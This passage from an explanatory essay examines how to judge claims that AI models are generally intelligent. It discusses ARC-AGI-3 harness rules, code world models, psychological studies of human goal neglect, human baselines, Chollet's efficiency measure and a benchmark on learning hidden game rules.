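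ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that results may come from either harness. The corresponding entry for GPT-6 is 99.95%, which matches Astra's score with the Provider Adapter, not its 62.7% with the Standard harness. The 100% for GPT-6.2 therefore probably comes from the Provider Adapter too. Until ARC Prize specifies the conditions, the 100% should not count as evidence that GPT-6.2 does not need the adapter.

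Several models now score almost as high, so the exact figure matters less. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.72%. Eight months earlier, no model could reach 1%. Smaller models are still far behind, with Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, at 2.82%. The argument that AI systems in general can't discover the rules of an unfamiliar game is therefore out of date, at least for games like these.

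TecStudio also relays complaints that GPT-6.2 Astra repeats steps in loops and interrupts long tasks to ask strange questions. These are only user reports, but a model could work out new games perfectly and still be unreliable at office work, because the games are short and give clear feedback, while a long office task may not give clear feedback.

### Which help is fair

A harness can also give a system too much help. In testing with Duke University before the release of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-built harness and scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew, but it scored zero on an unfamiliar game with the same approach. The first score mostly measured how well the builders understood the game.

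After OpenAI published its July results, Chollet ruled out harnesses built specifically to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepted general-purpose settings if their developers did not create them for ARC-AGI-3 and all users of the company's API (the interface through which other software uses a model) can turn them on. Reasoning retention and compaction meet both conditions, but the hand-built Duke harness does not.

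Chollet acknowledged that different companies' models would still run with different settings, which could make comparisons between them unfair. He considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

In March, he had rejected the suggestion that low scores were simply due to a basic prompt and a missing harness. He argued that if ordinary people could handle a new task without special preparation, a general intelligence should too. His July position is compatible with this, because a setting that preserves a model's memory isn't special preparation for one task. The July results show that a bare harness can hide a good deal of ability, but not that this happened to the March models. Opus 4.6 scored zero on the unfamiliar game even with extra help, which suggests that memory was not its only problem.

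Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* is more critical of Astra's 99.9% score. It describes the Provider Adapter as proprietary software that rival developers can't use, and reports critics' concern that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimization. Rivals' lack of access to the adapter is a reason not to rank Astra against other companies' models on that score, but not a reason to think the adapter solved the games. According to ARC Prize, the adapter preserves the model's reasoning and shortens its history. Neither would give the rules to a model that was bad at discovering them.

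Testers can draw much the same line for rulebook tasks. A harness may restate the position, keep the player's notes and show the player the rules again, because this help would work for any game and requires no knowledge of how to play it. It should not remove illegal moves from the options or warn the player about a rule that earlier models often broke. A score achieved with that kind of help may still be useful to someone who only wants a working product, but a critic can learn very little from it about whether the model can follow rules.

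### How a code world model works

Some kinds of help are harder to classify. One is the method in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, by Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues, in which a search algorithm chooses moves using a program that a language model wrote from the rules. The full procedure has several steps:

1. The system plays a few complete games at random and records the positions, legal moves and rewards.
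2. The language model receives the written rules along with these records, and writes a Python program that simulates the game.
3. Other software tests the program against the records. For each recorded move, the program has to give the same next position, reward and verdict on whether the move was legal.
4. If a test fails, the language model sees the error and revises the program. This continues until the program passes every test or the budget runs out.
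5. During a real game, Monte Carlo tree search uses the program to simulate possible continuations and picks a move.

The language model can also write functions that estimate how good a position is, which speeds up the search. These estimates can't be checked against a correct answer, so the researchers make several functions and keep the one that does best in a tournament.

In card games, a player can't see the opponents' cards, so the language model writes another function that guesses what they might be from everything the player has seen so far. The search can then try out moves against those guesses. In some experiments the records showed the hidden cards after the fact, but in others the system had only what a player would have seen.

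Lehrach and colleagues tried the method on ten games, including four they had invented for the study. Half of the ten had hidden information. The system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of the ten games.

The language model sees recorded play as well as the rules, so this task differs somewhat from the rulebook task that critics have in mind. Someone learning a new board game doesn't normally get a transcript with the legal moves marked. The records may correct a misreading of the rules before the model plays its first game.

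The tests also don't guarantee legal play, because they can only check situations that came up in the recorded games. If a rule applies only when a player has one piece left, a few random games might never reach that situation. A program that got the rule wrong could then pass every test and still make an illegal move in a real game. A careful person who had read the rule would not be misled by the passing tests.

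### Is the combination the system under test?

An AI system that uses a code world model to play a new game perfectly has arguably followed new rules. The language model did the part that requires understanding, which was turning ordinary English into an exact description of the game. Older general game-playing programs needed people to write that description. The search algorithm contained no information about any particular game. People also use external aids, and a player who works out moves on paper is still following the rules. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system in any case, and the whole system is what a customer would use.

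But people decided that the system should play at random, write a simulator, test it and then search. A model that can do each step when told to might never have thought of doing them in that order. Tree search will also play reasonably well with almost any correct simulator, so a win is evidence about the search as much as about the model. ARC Prize left such additions out of its official tests in March because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who build systems around it.

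Luo and colleagues suggest asking what the game or workflow supplies and what is left to the AI. In a code world model, the workflow supplies the plan, the tests and the search, while the AI interprets the rules. A correct program is therefore good evidence that the language model can understand written rules, perhaps with some help from the records, but weaker evidence that it could manage a new game by itself.

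ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and execute code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added three more to handle combat, predict how the guards on patrol would move, and check its predictions against what happened. The harness supplied a place to run code, but Astra decided for itself to write the programs and worked out what each game needed. That looks much more like general intelligence than filling in a template does. Still, ARC Prize rightly calls the results the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers couldn't run code.

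Even weak models can benefit from a setup that someone else designed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes The Duck, a system from Tufa Labs that won an open competition. It uses a small open-source language model and presents each game as a coding problem, with the game's state already stored in Python variables. Its success shows that the setup works, and much of the credit belongs to its designers.

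If a company says its chatbot with coding tools is an AGI, the tester should leave the tools on. An illegal move would then be stronger evidence against the claim than the same move made without tools, because the system had a way to check the move and either didn't use it or used it badly.

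## Compare with people doing the same task

If a model breaks a stated rule even though its harness was fair, its defenders can reply that people also break rules they know. A critic like Marcus asks only for human-level reliability, so to answer him the defenders have to show how often people break new rules and whether people stop when corrected.

Psychologists have studied a version of this problem since the early 1990s. The Cambridge psychologist John Duncan and his colleagues named it goal neglect in a 1996 paper. *Towards Validation of a New Computerised Test of Goal Neglect* quotes their definition: "disregard of a task requirement even though it has been understood and remembered".

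### People who know a rule and ignore it

In one of Duncan's tasks, thirteen side-by-side pairs of letters or numbers flash one after another on a screen in under six seconds. The participant has to read out the letters on one side and ignore any numbers. After the tenth pair, a plus or minus sign appears. A plus means the participant should watch the right side from then on, and a minus means the left.

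Duncan and Baddeley's *The central executive component of working memory* describes a study in which 90 adults aged 29 to 47 did this task. Fifteen of them ignored the sign throughout the first twelve trials, and fourteen of those stayed on the side where they had started. Yet all of them could state the rule when the experimenters asked, both before the start and after the twelve trials. The experimenters had also left the words PLUS and MINUS on the matching sides of the table as a reminder.

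The speed of the task doesn't fully explain these failures. After the first twelve trials, the experimenters had everyone repeat the rule. After each later trial, they asked half of them which sign they had seen and whether they had responded correctly. Seven of the fifteen soon began to follow the sign and did the rest of the task correctly, so they had probably been capable of it from the start.

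The participants also took the Culture Fair test, which measures general intelligence with unfamiliar shape puzzles. Nobody who scored more than one standard deviation above average (roughly the top sixth of the population) ignored the sign, while almost everyone more than one standard deviation below average did. Few people fell into either group, so the correlation between ignoring the sign and making errors on the test was only 0.38, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.54 among 41 people in their sixties, and 0.56 among 38 people in their forties who did a second task at the same time.

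Among the older people, vocabulary scores were almost unrelated to ignoring the sign (0.05). A critic might compare these people to a language model, which has an enormous vocabulary but may still fail to act on an instruction. The comparison is suggestive but doesn't show that both fail for the same reason.

Damage to the frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead, makes goal neglect much more common. Five of seven patients with mainly frontal injuries ignored the sign, compared with one in six of the 90 adults. Duncan and Baddeley also tested three other frontal patients, chosen because they had scored between 126 and 130 on a standard IQ test. These patients scored 30 points lower on average on the Culture Fair test. Evidently, a person can score high on one kind of intelligence test and still have serious trouble with new problems.

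### Longer instructions, more neglect

The group in their forties also had to press a key whenever a dot appeared above or below the letters. Everyone got both sets of instructions before starting. People missed an average of 3.2 dots in the first twelve trials when the dot instructions came first, and 6.6 when they came after the long explanation of the letter task. Duncan and Baddeley wanted to see this repeated with more people, since each group had only about nineteen.

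Duncan's group reported clearer evidence in 2008, which Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) summarize in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*. People were more likely to neglect a rule if the instructions had included more rules, even when they knew the other rules would not apply in the current round. Neglect depended on the total amount of instruction, not on how much people had to do at any one moment.

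The 2012 study tested 88 adults with IQs from 76 to 139. They learned five rules for responding to pairs of animal pictures and five for pairs of shapes. They had two seconds to respond to each display. Nobody could start until they had answered questions about every rule correctly. The researchers counted a rule as neglected if someone responded correctly less than a quarter of the time when it applied.

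By this measure, people neglected 28% of the rules. In 65% of those cases, they could still state the rule correctly at the end, so about 18% of the time they neglected a rule they remembered. Scores for using the rules correlated at 0.57 with Culture Fair IQ, and leaving out forgotten rules didn't change the correlation.

Language models also do worse when a prompt contains more rules, as Eliav found with essays, but each essay had to satisfy every rule at once. A tester could look for something closer to goal neglect by adding rules that never apply and seeing whether the model starts breaking the rules that do apply.

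### How much goal neglect excuses

The fifteen people who ignored the sign were all generally intelligent in the sense that matters for AGI, so their goal neglect is a counterexample to the claim that no general intelligence would keep breaking a clear rule. Critics can still limit the claim to fair conditions, and they could reasonably say that a six-second stream of letters is much harsher than an untimed board game.

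Defenders can't dismiss the failures as trivial, though. A correlation of 0.57 means about a third of the variation in how well people used the rules is associated with variation in their intelligence scores. If a machine's failures had a similar cause, they would be evidence of how well it can deal with new problems. But the correlation describes differences between people, and a model may ignore a rule for a reason that doesn't apply to people.

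The rate at which beginners make illegal moves in chess or another board game would be a more useful comparison. Without a measured rate, claims that people break the rules "all the time" or "almost never" rest on everyday experience. The 28% from the 2012 study is a poor substitute because of the two-second limit. A model that ignored 28% of the rules in an untimed game would probably be doing much worse than a person.

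### Which people to compare with

The definition of AGI should determine which people the tester chooses. Morris and colleagues use the median skilled adult, and Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult. The critics claim that people can read new rules and play legally at once, so the natural comparison is an ordinary adult who has just read the rulebook. An expert has had too much exposure to the game, and even hobbyists like those who took LudoBench probably learn from rulebooks better than most people.

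Comparisons with people can also confuse what a group can do with what one person can do. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people tested on the private tasks of the first ARC-AGI benchmark scored 97% and 98%, and solved every task between them. For the second version, the organizers required only that at least two people had solved each task. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, its author knew of nobody who had scored 100% on the tasks used to rank AI systems.

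ARC-AGI-3 uses a similar standard. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. In the results that ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists for the 25 public games, players finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and in fifteen of the games most players did not finish. The claim that "humans can solve 100% of the games" is therefore true of the testers as a group, even though a typical tester failed more often than not.

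Human failures need the same scrutiny as a model's, because some of those testers might have succeeded if they had kept going. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although players had about 20 minutes for each game, and solving a game earned them only $5 on top of their fee.

The benchmark also needs a human action count to compare with the AI's. At launch, this came from the second-best of the ten first-time players. The organizers left out the best player to avoid a freak result, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize switched to the median player on 14 April, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). One reason was luck, since in at least one level an early choice could rule out the shortest solution before the player could know it. The update also gave some extra credit for beating the baseline, so that one weak level would no longer ruin the score of an otherwise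 excellent game.

The score squares the ratio of human to AI actions, so it can depend heavily on which person the AI is compared with. Suppose the second-best person finishes a level in 20 actions and the median person in 30. An AI that takes 40 would score 25% against the second-best person and 56% against the median person. But ARC Prize said its changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point overall.

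Even the new baseline is more demanding than "median" suggests, because it excludes everyone who didn't finish the level. If only four of the ten people finish, the baseline is the third-best result among them. GPT-6 Astra, using the Provider Adapter, still took fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. It was better at discovering the rules of these games than most of the people who tried them.

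Other benchmarks rely on far fewer people. According to *VISTA* (2026), the human results for the GameWorld benchmark come from two computer science graduate students. Their results can show that the tasks are possible, but two people are too few to establish how well people usually do.

### AI GameStore

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, compared models with a larger group of people. They took 100 popular games from the online stores Steam and Apple's App Store and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write simplified versions, which people then tested and corrected. They recruited 106 people online, who each played ten games for two minutes apiece, so about ten or eleven people played each game. The researchers set the median human score on each game to 100.

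The best of the seven models averaged just over 8. The models scored less than 1 on 30% to 40% of the games and between 10 and 30 on most of the others, so this average doesn't mean that the best model usually played about 8% as well as a person. Ying and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply, and counted anything below 1 as 1. A model that scored 1 on 35 games and 25 on the other 65 would average about 8 by this method, but almost 17 by an ordinary average.

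The models did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out hidden rules. They received a description of each game, but players had to discover some of the mechanics themselves. The scores measure progress in the game, not compliance with the rules.

People played in real time, while the models' games paused every second so they could choose their next actions. Many models took at least 20 minutes to play two minutes of a game. Slow reactions don't seem to explain the gap, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games that required little timing. But these results are weak evidence about current systems, because the models were from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 have improved a lot since then.

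### Give people and models the same conditions

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) warns that human scores can vary with who takes part, how motivated they are, the time limit and the interface. A comparison of people and AI systems on a rulebook task has to control for these factors.

Time is hard to match because people and models work at different speeds. In AI GameStore, a person spent two minutes thinking during two minutes of play, while a model often spent ten times as long. In a turn-based game, the tester can avoid most of this problem by giving both as long as they need and reporting how long each took.

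People and models should also both be able to see the current position, look up the rules and take notes. Ying and colleagues gave their models a scratchpad, so a fair repeat of the study would give people a pencil and paper.

People normally learn a board game from someone who can answer questions. In the 2012 study, the experimenters corrected every misunderstanding of the rules before the test began. If the human players get that kind of help, the model should too. Otherwise, a model that misreads an ambiguous sentence will look worse than a person who asked what it meant.

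The tester must also decide what happens after a mistake. ARC-AGI-3's human players could restart a level whenever they liked, but had only one attempt at each game. The public chess leaderboard gives a model a second try after an illegal move. A person who loses at once for an illegal move would look much less reliable than one who can take it back, even if both make the same number of mistakes.

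Finally, testers sometimes discard results from people who weren't trying. *ARC-AGI-3* excluded a small number who rushed through the games with little effort. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out what people can do, but it makes people look more reliable than they would if everyone's results were counted.

### What happens after a correction

A critic can reply that people stop neglecting rules once someone corrects them, and the goal neglect studies largely support this. Some of the people in their sixties ignored the sign for two rounds. The experimenter then began pointing out each mistake, and by the end of the third round all of them had followed the sign. The people in their forties also started responding to the sign and the dots once they got explicit feedback.

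But people were much worse at noticing the problem by themselves. After eight trials, 16 of the original 90 adults had yet to follow the sign, and only one of them did so in the next four. Reminding the rest of the rule helped some of them, but was less effective than telling people about their mistakes.

Some patients with frontal lobe damage keep breaking a rule even after being corrected. Duncan and Baddeley describe a patient who was given scissors and string and told not to cut the string yet. The patient started cutting at once and continued after someone pointed out the mistake, while saying, "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it." If a model keeps breaking a rule after a clear correction, its behaviour looks more like this patient's than like that of the healthy adults, and the fact that people also make mistakes is a much weaker defence.

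The evidence on whether models repair their mistakes is less direct. Chollet and colleagues quote reasoning in which Claude Opus 4.5 writes that its solution may break one of a puzzle's constraints and that it will look again. They also describe a harness from the company Poetiq that repeatedly refines a model's answers using feedback. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. Models can evidently use feedback, but people designed the process that supplied it, and the task was to discover a rule rather than obey one.

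Models don't reliably notice their own failures either, as Claude Opus 5.5's robot runs in ICLWorld showed. We don't have a direct measurement of how often current models break a stated rule again after being told which rule they broke. The chess leaderboard could provide a rough one by reporting how often a second illegal move follows the first. But a model might find a legal move on its second try just by choosing something different, so it would be more informative to report how often models break the same rule again later in the game.

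In the letter task, once people had followed the sign successfully in one set of four trials, they very rarely failed a later set. A model, however, may repeat a mistake it had already fixed if the harness deletes the message containing the correction.

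## Decide how much slow learning and uneven skill should count

Suppose a model breaks a new rule under fair conditions, does so more often than people do, and keeps doing it after corrections. Critics often add that the model learns too slowly to be generally intelligent, because it needed an enormous amount of training to become competent at anything. They also say that its skill is uneven, since a model that writes good software may still do badly at a game a child could pick up. Evaluators should judge these two charges separately, because how fast a system learns doesn't determine how many things it can learn to do well.

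### Chollet's formula

The charge of slow learning usually rests on the definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills, which François Chollet set out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can buy skill by building in knowledge of a task or by training on unlimited data, so his measure divides a system's skill by its starting knowledge and its experience. In simplified form, each task contributes this much to a system's intelligence:

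`skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)`

- Skill is how well the system does the task once it has finished learning.
- Generalization difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is how much of a good solution the system has to work out for itself. If the simplest method that fits the practice examples also passes the test, the difficulty is 0 and the task contributes nothing.
- Priors are the share of a good solution that the system already has before it starts to practise.
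- Experience is the relevant information that the system receives during practice and has not yet absorbed.

The full measure averages these contributions over a range of tasks and gives more weight to the tasks that people value more.

Suppose two systems both start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 0.9 at a card game whose generalization difficulty is 0.5. The fast learner needs ten rounds, which give it experience of 0.4. The slow learner needs a hundred rounds, which give it experience of 1.4. Its experience can exceed 1 because it has to receive the same information several times. On Chollet's measure, the fast learner scores 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.9 and the slow learner scores 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 1.4) = 0.3. By this measure, the fast learner has shown three times as much intelligence in learning the game, although both play it equally well.

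A system that breaks the rules of one unfamiliar game, and never learns to play it properly, gets no credit for that game. But the measure is an average, so a single game hardly changes it. Chollet also wrote that general intelligence is a matter of degree, and he did not claim his definition was the only valid one. So even under the definition that suits the critics best, failing to learn a game lowers the estimate of a system's intelligence but does not by itself refute a claim of AGI.

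Nobody can calculate the measure exactly for a real model, because Chollet defined its terms by the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task, and no general method can find that program. Researchers have to count something simpler, such as practice games or actions.

Efficiency is also not enough without breadth. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a tiny system with 76,000 parameters and no training before it sees a puzzle. It solves at least 20% of the puzzles in the first ARC-AGI benchmark, learning each from the puzzle alone. Few systems have learned from so little data, but CompressARC can only solve these puzzles. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker seems right to accept that efficiency in acquiring skills is one sign of intelligence, but to doubt that intelligence is nothing more than that.

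### The teenage driver

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, often makes the same criticism with an example. A teenager can learn to drive with about twenty hours of practice, while companies have trained self-driving cars on vastly more. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* adds that language models have been trained on many books about driving and still can't drive a car.

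The usual reply is that the teenager did not start from nothing. In *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, one side of an online exchange argues that the practice hours only adapt what the teenager has already learned over years of life. By sixteen, someone awake for fourteen hours a day has spent about 82,000 hours seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do, and twenty hours of driving practice adds very little to that total.

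This reply rebuts the raw comparison of hours, but LeCun still has a good point. The teenager's 82,000 hours of general experience also prepared them to ski, cook and play cards, while millions of miles of training prepare a car only to drive. It is fairer to compare how much new practice each needs after its general education, and the teenager still seems to need far less.

Language models are also exposed to far more language than people are. Amii's *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies* says a language model trains on more than a trillion words, about 1,000 times as many as a typical 13-year-old has encountered. The essay *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates a person's exposure at about 200 million tokens, so a trillion tokens would be 5,000 times as much. It adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less language than that and are fully general intelligences.

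Part of the difference may come from size. The same essay compares about 100 trillion connections in a human brain with roughly 5 trillion parameters in a leading model, and larger models do learn more from the same text. But the equations researchers use to predict a model's errors have one term that depends on size and another that depends on the amount of data. Enlarging the model shrinks only the first term, so size alone may not let a model learn from as little text as a person does.

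### Whether the history of a skill matters

Defenders can accept all these figures and deny that they matter, because AGI concerns what a system can do, not how it came to do it. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) take this position in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a *Nature* article arguing that AGI is already here. The philosopher Elisa Freschi, in a comment on Daily Nous, quotes them as writing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good a player as one who took a year. In an article for the University of California, Erika Johnson reports that they regard speed and efficiency as possible products of general intelligence, not as part of it. They also complain that industry leaders demand instant learning from machines when nobody demands it from individual people.

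The chess example shows that slow learning doesn't make the resulting skill worse. It is less helpful when the dispute is about new games. If both masters had to learn shogi, most people would bet on the one who learned chess in a year. Still, nobody would say that the slower master lacked general intelligence, so the example establishes that a general intelligence can learn much more slowly than the best human learners.

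Freschi replied that the gap between an infant and a language model is too large for this comparison. She thinks the simplest explanation is that a baby recognizes patterns while a model relies on the sheer quantity of data. She may be right, but the size of the gap doesn't establish it, because a model could need a great deal of text to find a pattern and then use it just as a person would. To find out, someone has to test the model on cases its training did not cover.

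Tim Maudlin made a stronger objection in the same discussion. A large enough look-up table, with a suitable reply stored for every possible message, could pass any test conducted through a keyboard, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concluded that intelligence can't be just a matter of behaviour, so it matters how a system produces its answers. But no real system could hold a complete table, and one of practical size would have no entry for a newly written rulebook. A system that had learned general methods might still cope with the new rules. Success with new rules is therefore good evidence that a model doesn't only retrieve stored answers, however much training the model needed.

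Chen and his co-authors face another difficulty because they start from the premise that a general intelligence can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and learning an unfamiliar game from a short explanation is one of those tasks. *AI Learning Efficiency* similarly argues that a system unable to learn would be narrow by definition, however intelligent its other abilities seemed. Defenders can therefore set aside how much text a model read before its release, but they still have to account for how much information it needs in order to learn something new afterwards.

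Under definitions based on breadth or economic value, the original training should count for almost nothing, except as a reason to suspect that the model will struggle with tasks its training barely covered. Under Chollet's definition, the training counts directly, but only the part relevant to the task, such as the rulebooks a model has read before it plays a new board game.

### Evolution as a kind of training

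Defenders also argue that the comparison leaves out most of the process that produced human abilities. An automated analysis of the *Nature* article, also titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), quotes Chen and his co-authors as writing that the objection "ignores billions of years of evolutionary 'pre-training'". Evolution gave people built-in assumptions that make learning easier, while a model starts training with almost none. On this view, training has to do the work of both evolution and childhood, so it should be expected to take longer.

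People do inherit some useful knowledge. Chollet lists assumptions that infants seem to be born with, including that objects persist when out of sight, that some things pursue goals, and that small numbers can be added. He argues that a fair test should give people and machines the same assumptions. But he points out that evolution can pass on very little information, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a very long time. Other primates share most of this inherited knowledge. Nobody can have inherited the rules of draughts or the meaning of "discard two cards", so evolution doesn't explain how people learn these from so few examples.

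Evolution may instead have given people a better way of learning. The reply would then explain the human advantage without showing that models share it, and critics think models lack just such a way of learning. Chollet treats inherited learning strategies as part of intelligence, not as a head start that a tester should subtract.

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* instead compares the genome to the code that engineers write, and training to learning within a lifetime. If that is right, engineers have already done evolution's part, and the trillion words of training text all count as childhood learning. Neither comparison fits perfectly, because a genome doesn't contain a trained brain, and training also gives a model basic assumptions about the world that infants may have from birth. Evaluators can give the finished model and an educated adult the same new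 task and measure what each needs from then on. They don't need to settle which comparison is closer, because both concern how the model reached its present state.

### Learning in training, within a task and across tasks

Once trained, a model often needs very little instruction to follow a new rule. On the easiest computer tasks in ICLWorld, the strongest models usually followed an unfamiliar written rule after reading it once. Defenders of these models conclude that a system can learn slowly in training and quickly afterwards.

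The textbook Deep Learning with Python, which Chollet co-wrote, rejects this description, arguing that a model responds to a prompt by retrieving a function it learned in training rather than by acquiring a new skill. ICLWorld can't distinguish between these accounts, since its rules combine familiar operations such as sorting and capitalizing. However, people also understand a new rule by combining ideas they already have. If retrieving and combining old functions lets a model comply with any rulebook that an adult can follow, the distinction doesn't affect the critics' argument. It would matter if some rules required an idea that was new to the model, and people could grasp those rules but the model could not.

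Much of the disagreement arises because "learning" covers several things. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* gives learning to drive, solving an ARC-AGI puzzle and settling into a new job as examples of human efficiency, and asks whether they are really the same skill. For a language model, at least, they would happen in different places:

- Learning during training changes the parameters. It is very slow, but the developer pays for it once and every later conversation benefits.
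- Learning within a task uses only what is in the model's input. It can be very fast, as when GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels.
- Learning across tasks means getting better at later tasks because of earlier ones. Unless someone retrains the model, this depends on notes or records that the harness keeps.

Slow learning during training is compatible with AGI under most definitions. It becomes a serious problem if the system needs the same long training again for every new game, as AlphaZero did. A model that learned quickly within a task but carried nothing over to the next could follow almost any rulebook and still be a poor employee, because it wouldn't get better with experience.

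### Learning hidden rules from experience

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how well current models improve with practice. They wrote twenty text-based games with hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. The player receives a goal and a list of valid actions, and must learn from the results what works. Because every listed action is valid, the scores measure rule discovery and strategy, not compliance.

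Each model played fifteen of the games five times in a row and the five hardest ten times, then repeated the whole series twice from a blank start. Li and colleagues converted all the scores to a common scale and recorded the best score in each series, the average score, and the gain, which is the average of the last few games minus the average of the first few. Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game.

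| Player | Best score | Average score | Gain with practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |

The top human players scored higher than any model, as Li and colleagues emphasize, but those players were the best of more than twenty people, chosen again for each game. Claude Opus 5.5's best score was above the average for the top five students, and therefore above the average for all the students. The models had an advantage because they played through OpenCode, a harness that let them write and run programs. In one game they used programs to infer the hidden rules and check their predictions, while some students gave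 up testing in the later rounds.

The strongest models can clearly learn unfamiliar rules from a handful of games, and that learning is stored in the record of earlier games. Kimi K3 gained 16.9 points with practice when Li and colleagues kept the full record in its prompt, but only 0.3 when they erased it before each new game. The harness made a difference here too. GPT-5.6 Sol's best score rose from 57.0 to 74.3 when it used Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, instead of OpenCode.

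The students still learned better in some ways. The three best students in each game varied their play more than the models did. After a bad round, they set a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the models. Models more often kept using a strategy that only partly worked. In a game about making gems, one run of Claude Opus 5 concluded after several failures that more valuable gems were impossible to make, and it kept making the kinds it had already made.

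Half of the games tested whether a model had learned a rule or just a successful series of choices. In these games, the characters or the layout changed from round to round while the rule stayed the same. Li and colleagues compared how quickly models improved in these games and in versions where nothing changed. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per round when nothing changed and by 2.23 when the details changed. The difference was much smaller for Claude Opus 5, which improved by 4.10 and 3.51 points. In one game, Opus 5 applied what it had learned about earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from the beginning. Some weaker models kept choosing the same position on the menu after the menu had changed.

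A critic can fairly cite Sonnet 5's result as evidence of shallow learning, but that result doesn't describe every model. Li and colleagues did not run this comparison on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. They also did not test whether learning one game helps a model learn a different game faster, so their results provide little evidence about learning across tasks more broadly.

### Programming and new video games

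Julian Togelius and his co-authors combine slow learning and uneven skill in one argument. As NYU Tandon summarizes it, programming resembles a game with clear rules, definite goals and quick feedback from tests. Models have mastered it because their training included so much programming. They do badly at new video games, which their training did not cover in the same way, and their success at well-known games often depends on software built for each game. The researchers suggest that a truly general player should learn a new game in about the time a skilled person takes, perhaps tens of hours, without earlier exposure or massive simulation.

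Chollet and colleagues explain the unevenness similarly. In January 2026, they wrote that AI systems could reliably do tasks if their training text covered them well and the tasks gave feedback a program could check. They think human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in the same way.

Exposure may explain why models are good at programming. Even so, skill at programming is better evidence of general ability than skill at one video game, because each new program has its own requirements. A model that turns an unfamiliar rulebook into a working simulator, for example, has had to interpret rules that it never practised.

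The claim about new games should also be narrower. Results on ARC-AGI-3 and Learn2Play Bench show that the best current models can learn some kinds of game they have never seen. But those games are short and don't advance until the player acts, so the results don't show that a model could learn a long, fast commercial video game in tens of hours, which is the standard the NYU researchers proposed.

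### How uneven people are

Human ability is uneven too, sometimes in ways that resemble the failures of models. Chollet describes the puzzle of finding the shortest route through a set of points. People solve it almost perfectly when there are few points, probably because it resembles finding one's way around. When researchers ask for the longest route instead, people do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. Reversing one condition of a familiar task lowered GPT-4's performance in much the same way. People are also bad at multiplying ten-digit numbers in their heads and can hardly reason about shapes in four dimensions.

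Chen and his co-authors argue that uneven skill is compatible with general intelligence. According to Johnson, they define general intelligence as breadth across several domains and depth within them, and note that no individual can do every cognitive task. People can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, but nobody counts this against human intelligence.

This defence shows that gaps are compatible with general intelligence, but not that every kind of gap is. Most things a person can't do are things they haven't learned. Someone who has never played bridge can learn it, and this ability to fill gaps is a large part of what people mean by calling human intelligence general. Other gaps, such as the inability to reason in four dimensions, are common to everyone. A definition of AGI based on human ability excludes these shared gaps and counts only those where a machine falls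 below people. That is one-sided, but it follows from choosing human-level ability as the target. Chollet thinks human intelligence is highly specialized, but still considers such a standard necessary.

Daniel Story pointed out a related problem in a comment on Daily Nous. Chen and his co-authors define general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, but they call objections about physical tasks biased towards humans. A defender who excuses a gap in an AI's abilities should give a reason that follows from the definition, rather than say that people have gaps too.

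It may also be a mistake to put uneven systems on a single scale from narrow to general. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which are far better than people in some areas and far worse in others. Such a system could become more capable without passing through a human-like stage. The question of whether it is an AGI may then have no useful answer until someone lists the abilities an AGI must have.

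### Which gaps would count against generality

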